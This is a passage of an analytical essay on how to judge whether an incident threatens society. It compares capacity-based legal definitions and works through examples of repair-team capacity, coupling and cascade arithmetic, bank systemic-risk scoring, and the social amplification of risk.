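The EU's cybersecurity directive, usually called NIS2 (*Directive (EU) 2022/2555*, 2022), has one of the most direct legal versions of the test. It defines a large-scale cybersecurity incident as one that causes disruption that exceeds a member state's capacity to respond, or one that has a significant impact on at least two member states. The directive uses "exceeds" without the "may" in the OECD's wording. Because either condition is enough, an attack that significantly affects Spain and Portugal qualifies even if both countries cope easily.

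*From Cyber Security Incident Management to Cyber Security Crisis Management* (Ruohonen, Rindell and Busetti, 2025) discusses attacks in 2023 that compromised more than 20 Danish energy companies through a flaw in a firewall product. An update was available, but the companies had not installed it. Denmark's national response team raised the threat level for the energy sector to "very high". Ruohonen and colleagues conclude that the attacks reached the national level without becoming a crisis under EU law, presumably because Denmark coped and no other member state suffered significantly.

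They also wrote that they knew of no truly large-scale, pan-European cyber crisis. The software outage of July 2024 is hard to square with that view, because it stopped work in several member states and NIS2 counts any event that compromises the availability of data or services as an incident, whether or not there is an attacker. Part of the difficulty is that the EU's terms are unsettled. Ruohonen and colleagues report that the European Commission equates a large-scale incident with a crisis, whereas a recital to the directive, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Recital NIS2 69*, says that a large-scale incident may escalate into a crisis.

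A member state can request help from an EU cybersecurity reserve, which draws on the public sector and trusted outside parties. The reserve also covers "significant" incidents, a less serious class that can affect a single company, so a government can ask for help without showing that its own capacity has run out.

British doctrine from 2010 also let ministers step in well before local services failed. It set three levels above the purely local emergency. In a "significant" emergency, one lead department in London supported the local responders. A "serious" emergency had an impact so wide or prolonged that several departments had to coordinate their work from the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms (COBR). A "catastrophic" emergency, such as an industrial accident on the scale of Chernobyl, called for immediate direction from the centre because it had overwhelmed the local response or because ministers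 needed emergency powers. Overwhelmed capacity was a criterion only at this top level. At the lower two, the need for support or coordination was enough to bring in central government.

Under the Stafford Act, the US president can send federal aid to states for an emergency or a major disaster. The U.S. Code defines an emergency as any occasion on which the president determines that state and local efforts need federal help to save lives, protect property and public health, or avert a catastrophe. A major disaster is a natural catastrophe, or a fire, flood or explosion from any cause. The president must judge its damage severe enough to warrant federal aid that supplements the resources of states, local governments and relief organisations.

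A state can need a "supplement" long before it is overwhelmed. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) uses a stricter test. VLCT's *What is a Major Disaster Declaration?*, a guide for Vermont towns, cites FEMA for the rule that the damage must be "beyond the combined capabilities of state and local governments".

The list of causes also limits the law's use for technological failures. A cyberattack that shut every hospital in a state would be neither a natural catastrophe nor a fire, flood or explosion, so the president could declare only an emergency, even if the state's capacity had collapsed completely. FEMA's *Stafford Act* notes that federal aid for emergencies is more limited. Until 1988 the list for major disasters ended with "or other catastrophe", which need not have been natural. That year Congress narrowed the list and widened the emergency class, which previously had a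 similar list of its own, to "any occasion or instance".

Congress defined a "catastrophic incident" by the harm it causes, without reference to the capacity to respond. Under *6 USC 701*, it is a natural disaster, act of terrorism or other man-made disaster that results in extraordinary casualties, damage or disruption and severely affects the population, infrastructure, environment, economy, national morale or government functions in an area. A cyberattack could qualify as a man-made disaster, and officials could apply the label without working out how much capacity the state has left.

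Member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) added a "pandemic emergency" to the International Health Regulations in 2024. The term applies to a communicable disease that is already a public health emergency of international concern and meets four conditions: it is spreading widely to and within several states, exceeding the capacity of their health systems, causing substantial social or economic disruption, and requiring rapid, coordinated international action. A high risk is enough to meet each of the first three conditions. "At high risk of exceeding" is a much better phrase than "may test or exceed" because health officials can act before hospitals are full, but must argue that they probably will be.

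| Definition | Whose capacity | How far the strain must go | Other requirement or route |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN disaster (2009) | Affected community or society | Exceeded | Widespread losses also required |
| UN disaster (2017) | Affected community or society | No minimum | Serious disruption with losses required |
| OECD AI disaster | Affected community or society | Possible strain | Must also be a serious AI incident |
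| EU large-scale cybersecurity incident | A member state | Exceeded | Or significant impact on two member states |
| UK catastrophic emergency (2010) | Local responders | Overwhelmed | Or a need for emergency powers |
| US major disaster | States, local governments and relief organisations | Enough to warrant a supplement | Cause must be on the list |
| US catastrophic incident | None named | No minimum | Extraordinary casualties, damage or disruption required |
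| WHO pandemic emergency | Health systems of several states | Exceeded, or at high risk of it | Three other conditions also required |

### Working through an example

None of these definitions includes a method, but the arithmetic is simple. Suppose a faulty software update stops 400 water-pumping stations in one region. Local tanks hold enough water for four days. A repair team has to visit each station, and one team can restart two stations a day.

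The assessor begins by identifying the scarce resource, the one likely to run out first. Here it seems to be repair teams. At two stations per team per day, restarting 400 stations in four days takes 400 / (2 × 4) = 50 teams, and the region has 30. They would restart 240 stations before the tanks ran dry and leave 160 without water. The assessor can therefore conclude on the first morning, while every tap still works, that the region is overwhelmed.

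Mutual aid comes next. The country has 200 teams, of which 170 are outside the region. If 100 of those have to stay where they are to deal with ordinary breakdowns, 70 are free to travel. How many the region needs depends on how soon they arrive. If they start work after d days, the number of extra teams is

x = (400 − 2 × 30 × 4) / (2 × (4 − d)) = 80 / (4 − d).

| Extra teams start after | Extra teams needed | Free in the rest of the country |
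|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 20 | 70 |
| 1 day | 27 | 70 |
| 2 days | 40 | 70 |
| 3 days | 80 | 70 |

The country can cope if the teams start within two days, but not if they start after three. After four days, no number of teams can keep the water running. This is a practical reason not to read "exceeds" literally. A government that waited for proof that the region had failed would be waiting until the tanks ran dry, and by then the failure might have become national. An official working under a strict wording should therefore compare capacity with the demand expected over the coming days as well as with today's.

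The assessor then repeats the calculation for the next larger unit. If the same update stops the pumps in five such regions, the country needs 250 teams but has only 200, even if all of them abandon their ordinary work. The country is overwhelmed and has to seek help from abroad. The five regions cannot lend each other teams, just as New Orleans could not help southern Mississippi after Katrina. Mutual aid should count only if it comes from places the failure has not reached and probably will not reach.

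Other resources need the same check, because the one that falls furthest short of need limits the response. Suppose half of the 400 stations need a new controller as well as a visit, and the whole country has 120 controllers in stock. Then 80 stations stay dry until more controllers arrive from abroad, regardless of how many teams are available. The failure looked like a regional problem when only teams were counted, but the controller shortage makes it a national one. At Longview, the shortage was probably of specialist skill rather than responders.

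Real estimates are rougher than these, so the assessor can rerun the sum with a pessimistic and an optimistic figure. If a team can restart between 1.5 and 3 stations a day, the region's 30 teams will restart between 180 and 360 in four days. Both totals are below 400, so the verdict holds. If the optimistic figure were 3.5, the upper total would be 420, and the verdict would depend on which estimate was right. The assessor should tell ministers so.

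Counting people and equipment can also overstate supply. The UN General Assembly report includes management in coping capacity, along with awareness and resources. Thirty teams will get less done if nobody can tell them which stations have stopped, and a software failure may well disable the system that provides that information.

### A relative measure

The test compares harm with the means to respond to it, so the same harm can produce different results in different places. A region with 60 repair teams would have handled the 400 pumping stations without outside help, so the event that overwhelmed its neighbour would have been an ordinary emergency there. Critics can fairly object that a measure of threats to society shouldn't depend on how rich the victims are.

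The objection is more serious for the most severe incidents. Suppose an explosion in a rich country kills 2,000 people at once and injures 50. The hospitals can treat the injured, and the state can bury the dead, house the survivors and rebuild without outside help. Under the UN's 2009 wording, this would not be a disaster. An explosion that killed nobody but left 2,000 people with severe burns would strain the same hospitals far more. The capacity test is therefore a strange measure of how grave an event is, because it gives less weight to people who die at once than to people who survive with injuries.

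The test can also reward neglect, because a county that closes half its fire stations becomes easier to overwhelm and qualifies for outside help sooner. Governments usually signal that they are overwhelmed by asking for help, so the test can miss a disaster when a government is too proud to ask, or overstate one when a poor government exaggerates its need.

The usual reply is that the test decides who must help, while other measures assess how grave the harm is. On this reading, the test should be relative to local capacity. The region in the example needs 20 teams from elsewhere whether it is poor, unlucky or badly run. The laws mostly fit this reading, since a declaration under the Stafford Act releases federal aid and NIS2 is backed by a reserve. The rich country with 2,000 dead needs an inquiry and probably new laws, but it does not need foreign ambulances. The Dutch scale would put those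 deaths in class D, the second highest, regardless of how well the hospitals coped.

The reply works for the laws but not for the OECD's ladder, which Perset and Aranda present as a classification by severity of harm. Its lower levels measure harm, but "disaster", the level above "serious incident", measures capacity to cope. An AI failure that kills one person and disrupts a small town could therefore rank above one that kills 300 people in a country that carries on as normal. An assessor can avoid this problem by recording the harm score separately from the smallest unit that can cope alone. For the pumping-station case, the second entry would be "region overwhelmed, country coping if help arrives within two days".

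Response capacity also affects how much harm an incident does. A burned patient who can't get a bed may die, so the same explosion kills more people in a poor region. The relative measure reflects this difference, which a casualty count from the first hour would miss.

### Measuring capacity for AI risks in advance

The figure of 30 repair teams was made up. For harm from advanced AI, somebody has to find the real numbers for response capacity, preferably before they are needed. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this for whole countries. It builds on work such as *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, which argues that controlling which AI systems exist becomes less feasible as more developers can make them, so societies also need to get better at avoiding, resisting and repairing the harm.

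The framework has three parts. *Vulnerability* covers background conditions that make a society more prone to harm, such as heavy reliance on digital services. *Coping capacity* is what a society can use right after a shock, including emergency services and stocks of medicine. *Adaptive capacity* covers longer-term policies that reduce the danger, such as requiring companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Only coping capacity corresponds to the supply side of the capacity test, but the other two affect how much demand a shock creates. Gandhi and colleagues considered defining vulnerability as the harm that would follow if society did not respond. This would have been close to the demand side of the test, but they judged it too hard to measure.

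Tests of whether the response is overwhelmed rely on indicators, which are measurable stand-ins for things that nobody can observe directly. One suggested indicator for the supply of cybersecurity professionals is the number of people in a country who use GitHub, a website where programmers share code. That figure is easy to get, but it is a poor measure of how many people could restart a hospital's network outside working hours.

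Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia, using public data on cyber, chemical and biological risks. For biological risks they had an international index with detailed sub-scores, but they found nothing as useful for cybersecurity, and much of the other data was out of date. They identified possible improvements, such as larger stockpiles for health emergencies and more training for chemical and biological attacks. But they could not tell whether Australia's capacity was adequate, because they had neither a defined ideal level nor comparable scores for other countries. Many of their sources were rankings, which made the results relative, so Australia could rank above most countries even if every country was unprepared.

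A specific scenario would supply the missing baseline. The UN defines capacity assessment as a review of capacity against desired goals, and a government could set a goal such as keeping emergency care open during a cyberattack that disables 40 hospitals for a week. Planners could then count the technicians, spare machines and paper forms needed and compare them with what the country has. They would have to repeat the count often, since the framework describes a single moment and AI systems improve within months.

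The demand for repair teams is harder to estimate than the supply. The UK AI Security Institute's *Navigating the uncharted* reports a lack of reliable data on how different sectors use advanced AI. Without such data, a government that knows how many repair teams it has still cannot estimate how many places would need one on the same day if a widely used model failed.

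## Testing whether the failure will spread

A country can have enough repair teams to handle one failure and still be in trouble if that failure causes others. Under the coupling test, an event threatens society when the links between systems let a failure in one, such as the power grid, stop others, such as the phone network and the water supply. Coupling is the degree to which systems, or the parts of one system, depend on one another. When it is tight, a failure spreads before anyone can step in.

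Under this test, a fault in the computers that settle payments between banks ranks above an airliner crash, because the fault can leave millions of people without their wages, while the crash disrupts little else. The result depends on how systems are connected rather than on the damage so far, so an assessor can apply the test in the first hour if somebody knows those connections.

### Perrow's two dimensions

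*Accidents, Normal* summarises a theory that the sociologist Charles Perrow developed after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Perrow sorts systems along two dimensions. One is interactive complexity, the potential for parts to affect each other in ways that designers and operators did not expect. For example, if a chemical plant uses waste heat from one process to warm another, a fault in the first can upset the second. In a linear system, parts affect each other in a sequence that people can follow.

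The other dimension is coupling. In a tightly coupled system, people cannot delay the process or change the order of its steps, and they have few spare supplies or staff. In a loosely coupled system, they can delay a step or find a substitute.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dam | Nuclear plant |
| Loose coupling | Assembly line | University |

Engineers can easily understand a crack in a dam, but they cannot isolate the crack from the water behind the dam. On an assembly line, a fault in the middle does not interact in unexpected ways with one near the end, and workers can usually stop the line to make repairs. A university has many unexpected interactions, but it can replace an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision. A nuclear plant combines interactions that are hard to foresee with processes that are hard to stop.

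Perrow expects accidents in systems like the nuclear plant because every part of a system can fail. Engineers add alarms and backups to catch the failures they foresee, but sooner or later two or more small failures combine in a way that nobody foresaw. Complexity keeps the operators from understanding what is happening, and tight coupling lets the trouble spread before they work it out. The accident at Three Mile Island involved four failures. Three of them had happened before, the fourth was in a newly installed safety device, and operators could have handled any one of them on its own. The instruments gave correct but misleading readings, and the operators made things worse by following their training. More than half of the core melted. Perrow calls such an accident "normal" because it follows from the design of the system, however rare it is.

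Perrow also argues that systems that are both tightly coupled and complex need two conflicting kinds of command. Tight coupling requires central control, because there is no time to consult and only the top of the organisation sees the whole system. But only the people closest to the equipment can make sense of the small, odd failures that occur in complex systems, so they need to make the decisions. He doubts that one organisation can do both, which should worry any government that plans to manage the response to a cascading crisis from a single room.

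The theory explains fewer disasters than its fame suggests. Perrow does not count Bhopal, Chernobyl, the *Challenger* space shuttle or the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill as system accidents, because he thinks large and avoidable mistakes caused them. The gas leak at Bhopal in India killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people by his figures. The US government later counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years with the same catastrophic potential. None of them caused a similar disaster, because other conditions were missing, such as the wrong wind direction or many unwarned people living nearby. An assessor can therefore infer little about the harm outside a plant from tight coupling inside it.

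The turn of the year 2000 exposed a similar gap. Many experts feared that computers unable to handle the new date would fail together and bring each other down. Engineers repaired a great many systems in advance. Some cash machines, power plants and traffic lights failed anyway, but these failures stayed isolated. Perrow concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than he and others had thought, and that his theory fits single systems, which may be only loosely linked to one another. The evidence is weakened by the fact that so many people were watching for failures that night and would have caught many of them early. It still shows that to judge a threat to society, an assessor needs to know how tightly the failed system is coupled to *other* systems. A nuclear plant may be tightly coupled inside, but if it is one of 50 plants on a grid, the grid may be able to do without it for a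 week.

### The reply from high-reliability research

Researchers including La Porte, Consolini and Roberts thought Perrow was too pessimistic. They studied two aircraft carriers, American air traffic control, the managers of a utility grid and firefighting teams, all of which seemed to do dangerous work with very few accidents. They attributed this record to agreement on safety as a goal, constant learning from accidents and near misses, a culture of reliability and plenty of backup equipment. If they are right, an assessor should look at both how a system's parts are connected and how well people run it.

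*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) argues that the organisations in these studies were neither complex nor tightly coupled in Perrow's sense. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers decoupled it by dividing the sky into sectors, limiting interaction between sectors, and keeping aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. An aircraft carrier in peacetime also has slack, because it can delay or divert its planes. The high-reliability researchers themselves wrote that people in these organisations knew almost everything technical about their work, which is hard to reconcile with the unforeseeable interactions that Perrow calls complex.

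I cannot easily find a full answer to this objection in the original case studies, but the objection does not justify Perrow's pessimism either.

Dulac and colleagues point out that the only safety measure he considers in depth is redundancy, or backup parts, which do add complexity. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But engineers can also make a system simpler by replacing a hazardous material with a harmless one, removing unnecessary connections, or building in points where operators can cut one part off from the rest.

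The two camps disagree about whether accidents are inevitable, but evidence from both supports decoupling as a way to contain them. After an incident, the practical question is whether anyone can separate the failed part from the rest of the system, and how fast.

### Trying to measure complexity and coupling

Perrow's chart has no units, so two assessors can put the same system in different places. Sammarco's *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems* quotes Hopkins's 1999 complaint about "ill-defined concepts" and the lack of criteria for measuring complexity and coupling.

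A researcher named Wolf developed an index of complexity for oil refineries. Wolf treated each refinery as a network of processing units, pipes and control points, and counted these to estimate how many states the plant could be in. Refineries with high complexity and tight coupling had more accidental releases, fires and explosions, as Perrow would expect. But the index works only for refineries and covers only accidents on site.

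Sammarco tried to do the same for computer systems. In an experiment, 32 people operated a simpler and a more complex version of a simulated lighting control system, then rated how predictable, observable and usable each was. All three ratings were lower for the more complex version. Of 15 measures that Sammarco calculated from a diagram of the system's internal dependencies, five correlated with the ratings. This is useful for a designer who wants to simplify a product before building it. The measures do not help much in predicting whether a failure will spread, because they describe complexity but not coupling.

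Nobody seems to have produced a general coupling score that an official could look up during a crisis. Researchers in finance and risk governance have instead defined what it means for a whole system to fail.

### What makes a risk systemic

Kaufman and Scott (2003), in *What Is Systemic Risk, and Do Bank Regulators Retard or Contribute to It?*, define systemic risk as the risk of breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to its individual parts. The evidence for it is that most or all of the parts move together, as when many banks in a country fail at about the same time. An observer can check for this joint movement, but it appears only once many of the parts are already in trouble, which limits its use as an alarm.

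Kaufman and Scott found that writers on banking used the term "systemic risk" for three different processes. In a big shock, one event, such as a deep recession, hits nearly every bank at once. In a chain reaction, bank A defaults on its debt to bank B, which then cannot pay bank C. In what they call a common shock or reassessment shock, bank A's failure leads people to pull their money out of other banks with similar investments, even if those banks have no dealings with A. The three can look alike, but they need different responses. Officials can stop a chain reaction by supporting bank B or cutting a link between banks, but neither step would help much if every bank held the same bad loans.

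The OECD's *Emerging Systemic Risks in the 21st Century* (2003) mostly set aside financial risk and defined a systemic risk as one that affects "the systems on which society depends", such as health, transport and telecommunications. This adds a condition about which system fails. The collapse of every firm that sells collectible stamps would be systemic by Kaufman and Scott's definition, but not by the OECD's, because society doesn't depend on those firms. However, the OECD's definition doesn't say how serious the effect must be, so even an ordinary flu season could count, since it affects the health system every winter.

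In its *Guidelines for the Governance of Systemic Risks* (2018), the International Risk Governance Center (IRGC), a research centre in Lausanne, adopts a definition of systemic risk by Centeno and colleagues, in which individual failures, accidents or disruptions threaten a system "through the process of contagion". The IRGC warns that connections make a system more efficient, but less resilient if they are too tight and there is no buffer. It also observes that everyone is responsible for some part of such a system, but nobody has the authority to act on the whole.

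Some of the IRGC's examples fit its definition poorly. The Aral Sea in Central Asia had shrunk to a tenth of its size by 2007 because irrigation projects had diverted the rivers that fed it. The sea shrank through decades of overuse, and no single failure spread by contagion until the dry seabed began to produce toxic dust storms. The case illustrates a different point in the guidelines, that a system can pass a threshold and fail to recover even after the cause is gone.

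A definition from 2009 comes closest to the coupling test. *The Reduction of Systemic Risk in the United States Financial System* quotes it from a report that three international financial bodies wrote for the G20 governments. It requires a disruption to financial services that comes from damage to all or part of the financial system and could seriously harm the real economy. The harm has to leave the system where it began. (The EU AI Act gives "systemic risk" a legal meaning of its own.)

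A regulator cannot tell from any of this which firms to watch. *Defining Systemic Risk Operationally*, written six years after Kaufman and Scott's article, describes the term "systemic risk" as still too vague to classify firms in advance.

### How regulators score banks

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and regulators, has since built a score for this purpose. It covers the world's largest banks and has five equally weighted categories.

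| Category | What the regulators count |
|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures, such as loans and investments |
| Interconnectedness | Lending to and borrowing from other financial firms, and securities issued |
| Substitutability | Payments handled, assets held for clients, and securities underwritten or traded |
| Complexity | Privately traded derivatives, assets that are hard to value, and securities held for trading or sale |
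| Cross-border activity | Claims and debts in other countries |

For each indicator, regulators divide the bank's figure by the total for all the banks in the sample and multiply by 10,000, so a bank with 1 percent of the total gets 100 points. They combine the indicators within each category and then average the five categories. A bank that reaches 130 points counts as globally systemic and has to hold extra capital, with higher scores requiring more.

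The substitutability category has a cap of 500 points, because a few banks dominate payments and custody and would otherwise get very high scores. Suppose a specialist bank has 8 percent of the total in that category and only 0.2 percent in each of the other four. Without the cap, it would score (800 + 4 × 20) / 5 = 176 points and count as systemic. With the cap, it scores (500 + 4 × 20) / 5 = 116 and does not, although supervisors can add a bank by judgment in exceptional cases. An assessor who borrows the method for other sectors should probably leave the cap out, because the coupling test should find small suppliers that nobody can replace.

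The equal weights are a judgment. The scores are relative, so if every bank doubled its lending to every other bank, the system would be more tightly coupled but no score would change. The score also leaves out the other banks' capital, which determines whether a failure spreads further.

Kaufman and Scott explain that a failure travels down a chain of banks only if the loss at each bank exceeds its capital, so a bank with enough capital stops the chain. They illustrate this with Continental Illinois, the seventh-biggest American bank, which failed in 1984 when nearly 2,300 other banks had deposits with it or had lent it money. The government protected all the creditors, so no bank lost anything. The staff of a congressional committee calculated that, without this protection, 27 banks would have become insolvent if creditors had lost 60 cents of every dollar. None would have if creditors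 had lost ten cents, which is still more than twice the loss the failure actually caused.

These figures cover direct losses, not the panic that might have followed. Kaufman and Scott, writing before the 2008 crisis, found little evidence that one bank's failure had ever caused sound banks in the United States to fail. The IRGC describes the 2008 crisis as financial contagion, with credit problems spreading quickly across institutions and markets after a housing bubble burst. Much of this apparent spread could equally have been a common shock, since many of the institutions had invested in the same housing market.

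### The arithmetic of a cascade

A simple formula shows how the size of a cascade depends on the strength of the links. Let m be the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes. The first failure causes m others. Each of those causes m more, which makes m² in the next round, then m³, and so on. The expected total T, including the first failure, is

T = 1 + m + m² + m³ + …

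Multiplying both sides by m gives mT = m + m² + m³ + …, which is the same series without the 1. Subtracting it leaves T − mT = 1, so if m is below 1,

T = 1 / (1 − m).

| Further failures caused by each failure (m) | Expected total |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 100 |

The total rises slowly at first and then very fast as m approaches 1. Raising m from 0.5 to 0.6 adds half a failure on average, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 adds ten. Small changes, such as a firm dropping its backup supplier to save money, can therefore greatly increase the total when m is already close to 1. Estimates of the total also become unreliable in this range. An analyst who puts m at 0.9, give or take 0.05, should expect a total between about 7 and 20.

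When m is 1 or above, the series has no finite sum and the chain can run through the whole system, but it may also die out by itself. Suppose each failure has a 60 percent chance of causing two more and a 40 percent chance of causing none, so that m is 1.2. Let q be the chance that the chain dies out. This happens if the first failure causes nothing, or if it causes two failures and both of their chains die out, so q = 0.4 + 0.6q². The smaller solution, q = 2/3, is the right one here. Two out of three such chains die out, so officials who have seen a few harmless ones may wrongly conclude that the system is safe.

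The formula makes four assumptions that real networks violate: that every failure has the same average effect, that failures act separately, that there is always another healthy system to hit, and that nothing changes while the cascade runs.

Some systems have far more dependants than others. In the 60-cent scenario, Continental Illinois's failure would have brought down 27 banks. If each of those and later failures had caused 0.5 more on average, the expected total would have been 1 + 27 / (1 − 0.5) = 55, rather than the 2 that the basic formula gives. An average taken over thousands of small banks would have hidden Continental's effect.

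Losses from separate failures also add up. In the same scenario, another 56 banks would have lost between 50 and 99 percent of their capital. They would have survived Continental's failure, but a second loss of the same size would have used up the rest. A cascade model that treats each failure separately would classify these banks as safe both times.

A shared cause can start many chains of failure at once, so an event can be enormous even when the links between systems are weak. If a faulty component stops n systems at the same time, and each failure causes an average of m others, with m below 1, the expected total is n / (1 − m). With m at 0.5, 400 initial failures lead to an expected total of 800.

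Finally, m changes with time and with the size of the shock. Repairs and emergency measures lower it, and it rises as batteries and stocks run out. The OECD's *Strategies to Govern Systemic Risks* describes a computer model of nearly all of Austria's firms and banks and the financial contracts between them. In the model, a very large flood can have entirely different economic effects from a moderate one, partly because the government and the banks run short of money for rebuilding. A value of m estimated from moderate floods would therefore be wrong for a very large one. The formula also overstates the total once a cascade has reached most of a small network, because few healthy systems are left to fail.

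### Cascades between infrastructures

Most published claims about cascades rest on a few famous blackouts. A Dutch team built a broader record by logging news reports of serious infrastructure failures around the world every day. Their database grew from about 2,375 entries when they first analysed it to more than 4,500 by June 2009 (Luiijf, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues, 2010, *Empirical findings on European critical infrastructure dependencies*).

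In *The State and the Threat of Cascading Failure Across Critical Infrastructures*, Van Eeten, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues (2011) used these reports to test the common view that cascades are rare, unpredictable and catastrophic. They found that cascades were not rare, but that most stopped quickly, and that they centred on energy and telecommunications. They found hardly any reports of loops, in which a failure in one sector damages a second sector, which then makes the first failure worse.

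This suggests that m in the formula is usually well below 1. A database of this kind could also be used to estimate m. If m is below 1 and every chain has ended, m equals the share of all failures that were caused by other failures. For example, if other failures caused 30 of every 100 recorded failures, m would be about 0.3 and the average cascade would contain about 1.4 failures.

News reports are an uneven source for such a calculation. Journalists cover a blackout in a capital more readily than a broken water main that a blackout caused two days later, so they probably miss many of the second and third failures in a chain. Loops are especially easy to miss, since a reporter would need to know why the power company's repairs were slow. Roelofsma, in an inaugural lecture at The Hague University of Applied Sciences, cites a loop in the Italian blackout of 2003, when a power failure disrupted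 telecommunications, which then caused further power failures. The data also end in 2009, before many companies moved their computing to a handful of large cloud providers.

Even so, the findings are a sensible starting point for an assessor. A failure in energy or telecommunications deserves an immediate check for spread. In other sectors, the assessor can usually expect the failure not to spread unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise.

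### What to look up after an incident

An assessor who has neither a coupling score nor a reliable value for m can still find out a good deal from four questions:

1. Which other systems use the same supplier, software or component?
2. What can the dependants use instead, and is there enough of it for all of them at once?
3. How long can each dependant keep going without the failed service?
4. Does the repair need anything that the failure has stopped?

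A shared supplier can make systems fail together even when they have no contact with each other, as in the software outage of July 2024. Engineers call this a common-mode failure. Naghshbandi, Varga and Dolan (2020), in *Review of emergent behaviours of systems comparable to infrastructure systems*, trace it to a lack of diversity, and warn that buyers of off-the-shelf components often know little about them and have little control over them. Some shared parts are easy to overlook. Pescaroli, Wicks and colleagues (2018), in *Increasing Resilience to Cascading Events*, compared solar storms with cyberattacks and found that both could spread through the same weak points, including satellite navigation and remote-control systems. An assessor can check for these weak points before anyone knows what caused the failure.

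Substitutes often provide less cover than plans suggest. Ten hospitals may each have a contract for an emergency generator with the same hire company, which owns only four, so the assessor has to count generators rather than contracts.

The remaining two questions are best answered together. Suppose a fire at a substation cuts power to a city, and engineers expect to restore it in 10 hours. A system that depends on that power fails if its reserve runs out before the power returns.

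| Dependant | Reserve | Power back after 10 hours | Power back after 30 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone network | 4 hours of battery | Fails | Fails |
| Water supply | 24 hours in tanks | Keeps going | Fails |
| Hospitals | 48 hours of generator fuel | Keep going | Keep going |

The engineers estimate that the failure will spread only to the phone network. But the repair crews use that network to coordinate. If losing it after four hours extends the repair to 30 hours, the water supply will fail too. The event would then disable two other sectors, enough to meet the Dutch "domino" criterion for the most critical infrastructure. Only the answer to the fourth question has changed. Hospitals need water as well as power, so the assessor also has to check how long they can operate without running water. The Iberian blackout of April 2025 similarly disrupted phones and trains across two countries.

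A few satellite phones for the repair crews would have kept this failure to one sector. Such links between sectors cost less to cut when an assessor finds them early.

Private operators hold most of the answers, but they may not know their own suppliers' suppliers and may not want to tell a government what they do know. The OECD's chapter on governing systemic risks recommends that governments set up ways to share this information with operators and develop measures to identify the assets that pose the greatest systemic risk. Both take years, and an official who waits until a power cut to ask operators how long their backup batteries last may be unable to reach them because the phones have failed too.

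## Testing for loss of public trust

Under the trust test, an event threatens society when it leads many people to stop relying on institutions they need, such as banks, hospitals or the government. One bank's collapse can start withdrawals from others, and parents may refuse a safe vaccine after hearing that a different one harmed children. These failures spread through people's behaviour, so a map of technical links, such as shared suppliers or power cables, would not show them.

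Risk bodies count public reaction as part of an event's size because it has effects that casualty figures leave out. The usual example is the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) judged that the radiation it released was unlikely to kill anyone. But the accident devastated the utility that owned the plant and led to stricter regulation, more opposition to nuclear power and reduced operation of reactors worldwide.

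Analysts usually multiply the probability of an event by the harm it would do, so the certain loss of one life counts the same as a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 1,000. Most people don't see these as equal, and they also care whether they chose the risk and can control it. Kasperson and colleagues argue that the indirect losses after an accident often depend less on the number of injuries than on whether people think the responsible institutions managed the risk competently and fairly.

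### How a small event can cause large losses

Kasperson and colleagues proposed a two-stage framework, the social amplification of risk, to explain why events that experts consider minor sometimes provoke huge reactions.

First, news of the event spreads as scientists, regulators, journalists, campaigners and friends each pass on part of what they have heard and add their own interpretation. The reaction tends to be stronger if coverage is heavy, experts dispute the facts, the story is dramatic, or it uses words with strong associations. During the Three Mile Island accident, a report that a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor might explode within two days frightened people far beyond Pennsylvania. Jagiello and Hills (2018) cite an experiment by Moussaïd and colleagues in which people passed a message about a controversial topic along a chain, and the risk it described grew with retelling.

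In the second stage, people decide what the news means and act on it. They may avoid a product, sell a house, join a protest or demand a new law. These actions cause secondary losses, which other people react to. The effects can spread from the company to its industry, and then to other technologies. Kasperson and colleagues thought that Three Mile Island might have made people more worried about chemical manufacturing and genetic engineering.

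In the late 1980s Switzerland recalled 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or because of bacterial contamination and ordered it incinerated. Rival French producers were pleased at first, but then worldwide consumption of the cheese fell by more than 25 percent, whoever made it. Such a loss can exceed the original one. If a recall destroys €2 million worth of a product that normally sells for €40 million a month, and sales then fall by 25 percent for six months, producers lose 0.25 × 40 × 6 = €60 million in sales, or 30 times the value of the destroyed stock.

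Most of that €60 million would not be a loss to society, however, because people who avoid one cheese usually buy another. An assessor should subtract what other producers gain. Those gains were probably smaller after Three Mile Island, since a country can't replace its power stations as easily as a shopper can switch cheeses.

Public reaction can also increase the physical danger. After Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, although shutdown and restart are by far the riskiest phases of operation.

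People can also underreact to a risk, which Kasperson and colleagues call attenuation. They give smoking, indoor radon and driving without a seat belt as examples of serious risks that attracted little public interest. By contrast, *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation* (Kasperson, 2012) treats low-level radiation as an especially clear case of strong concern about a risk that experts rate as fairly minor.

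Public concern can even affect what experts study. In 1984 many Americans were worried about chemicals in food and groundwater, and the Environmental Protection Agency concentrated on those two routes when it assessed the pesticide ethylene dibromide, although it knew that leaded petrol was also a significant source. The public therefore heard about cancer risks from tainted food and water but not from the air.

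Kasperson and colleagues called their framework "fledgling" and left open whether it would ever predict which events the public would react to. It gives an assessor a good list of places to look for secondary losses, but it can't predict in the first hour whether those losses will occur. They also rejected the distinction between "true" and socially distorted risk, because public reaction partly determines the consequences. That is reasonable when estimating an accident's total losses. But the radiation dose near Three Mile Island didn't depend on what the newspapers printed, so an assessor still needs to record the direct harm separately from the reaction to it.

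### Small accidents as signals

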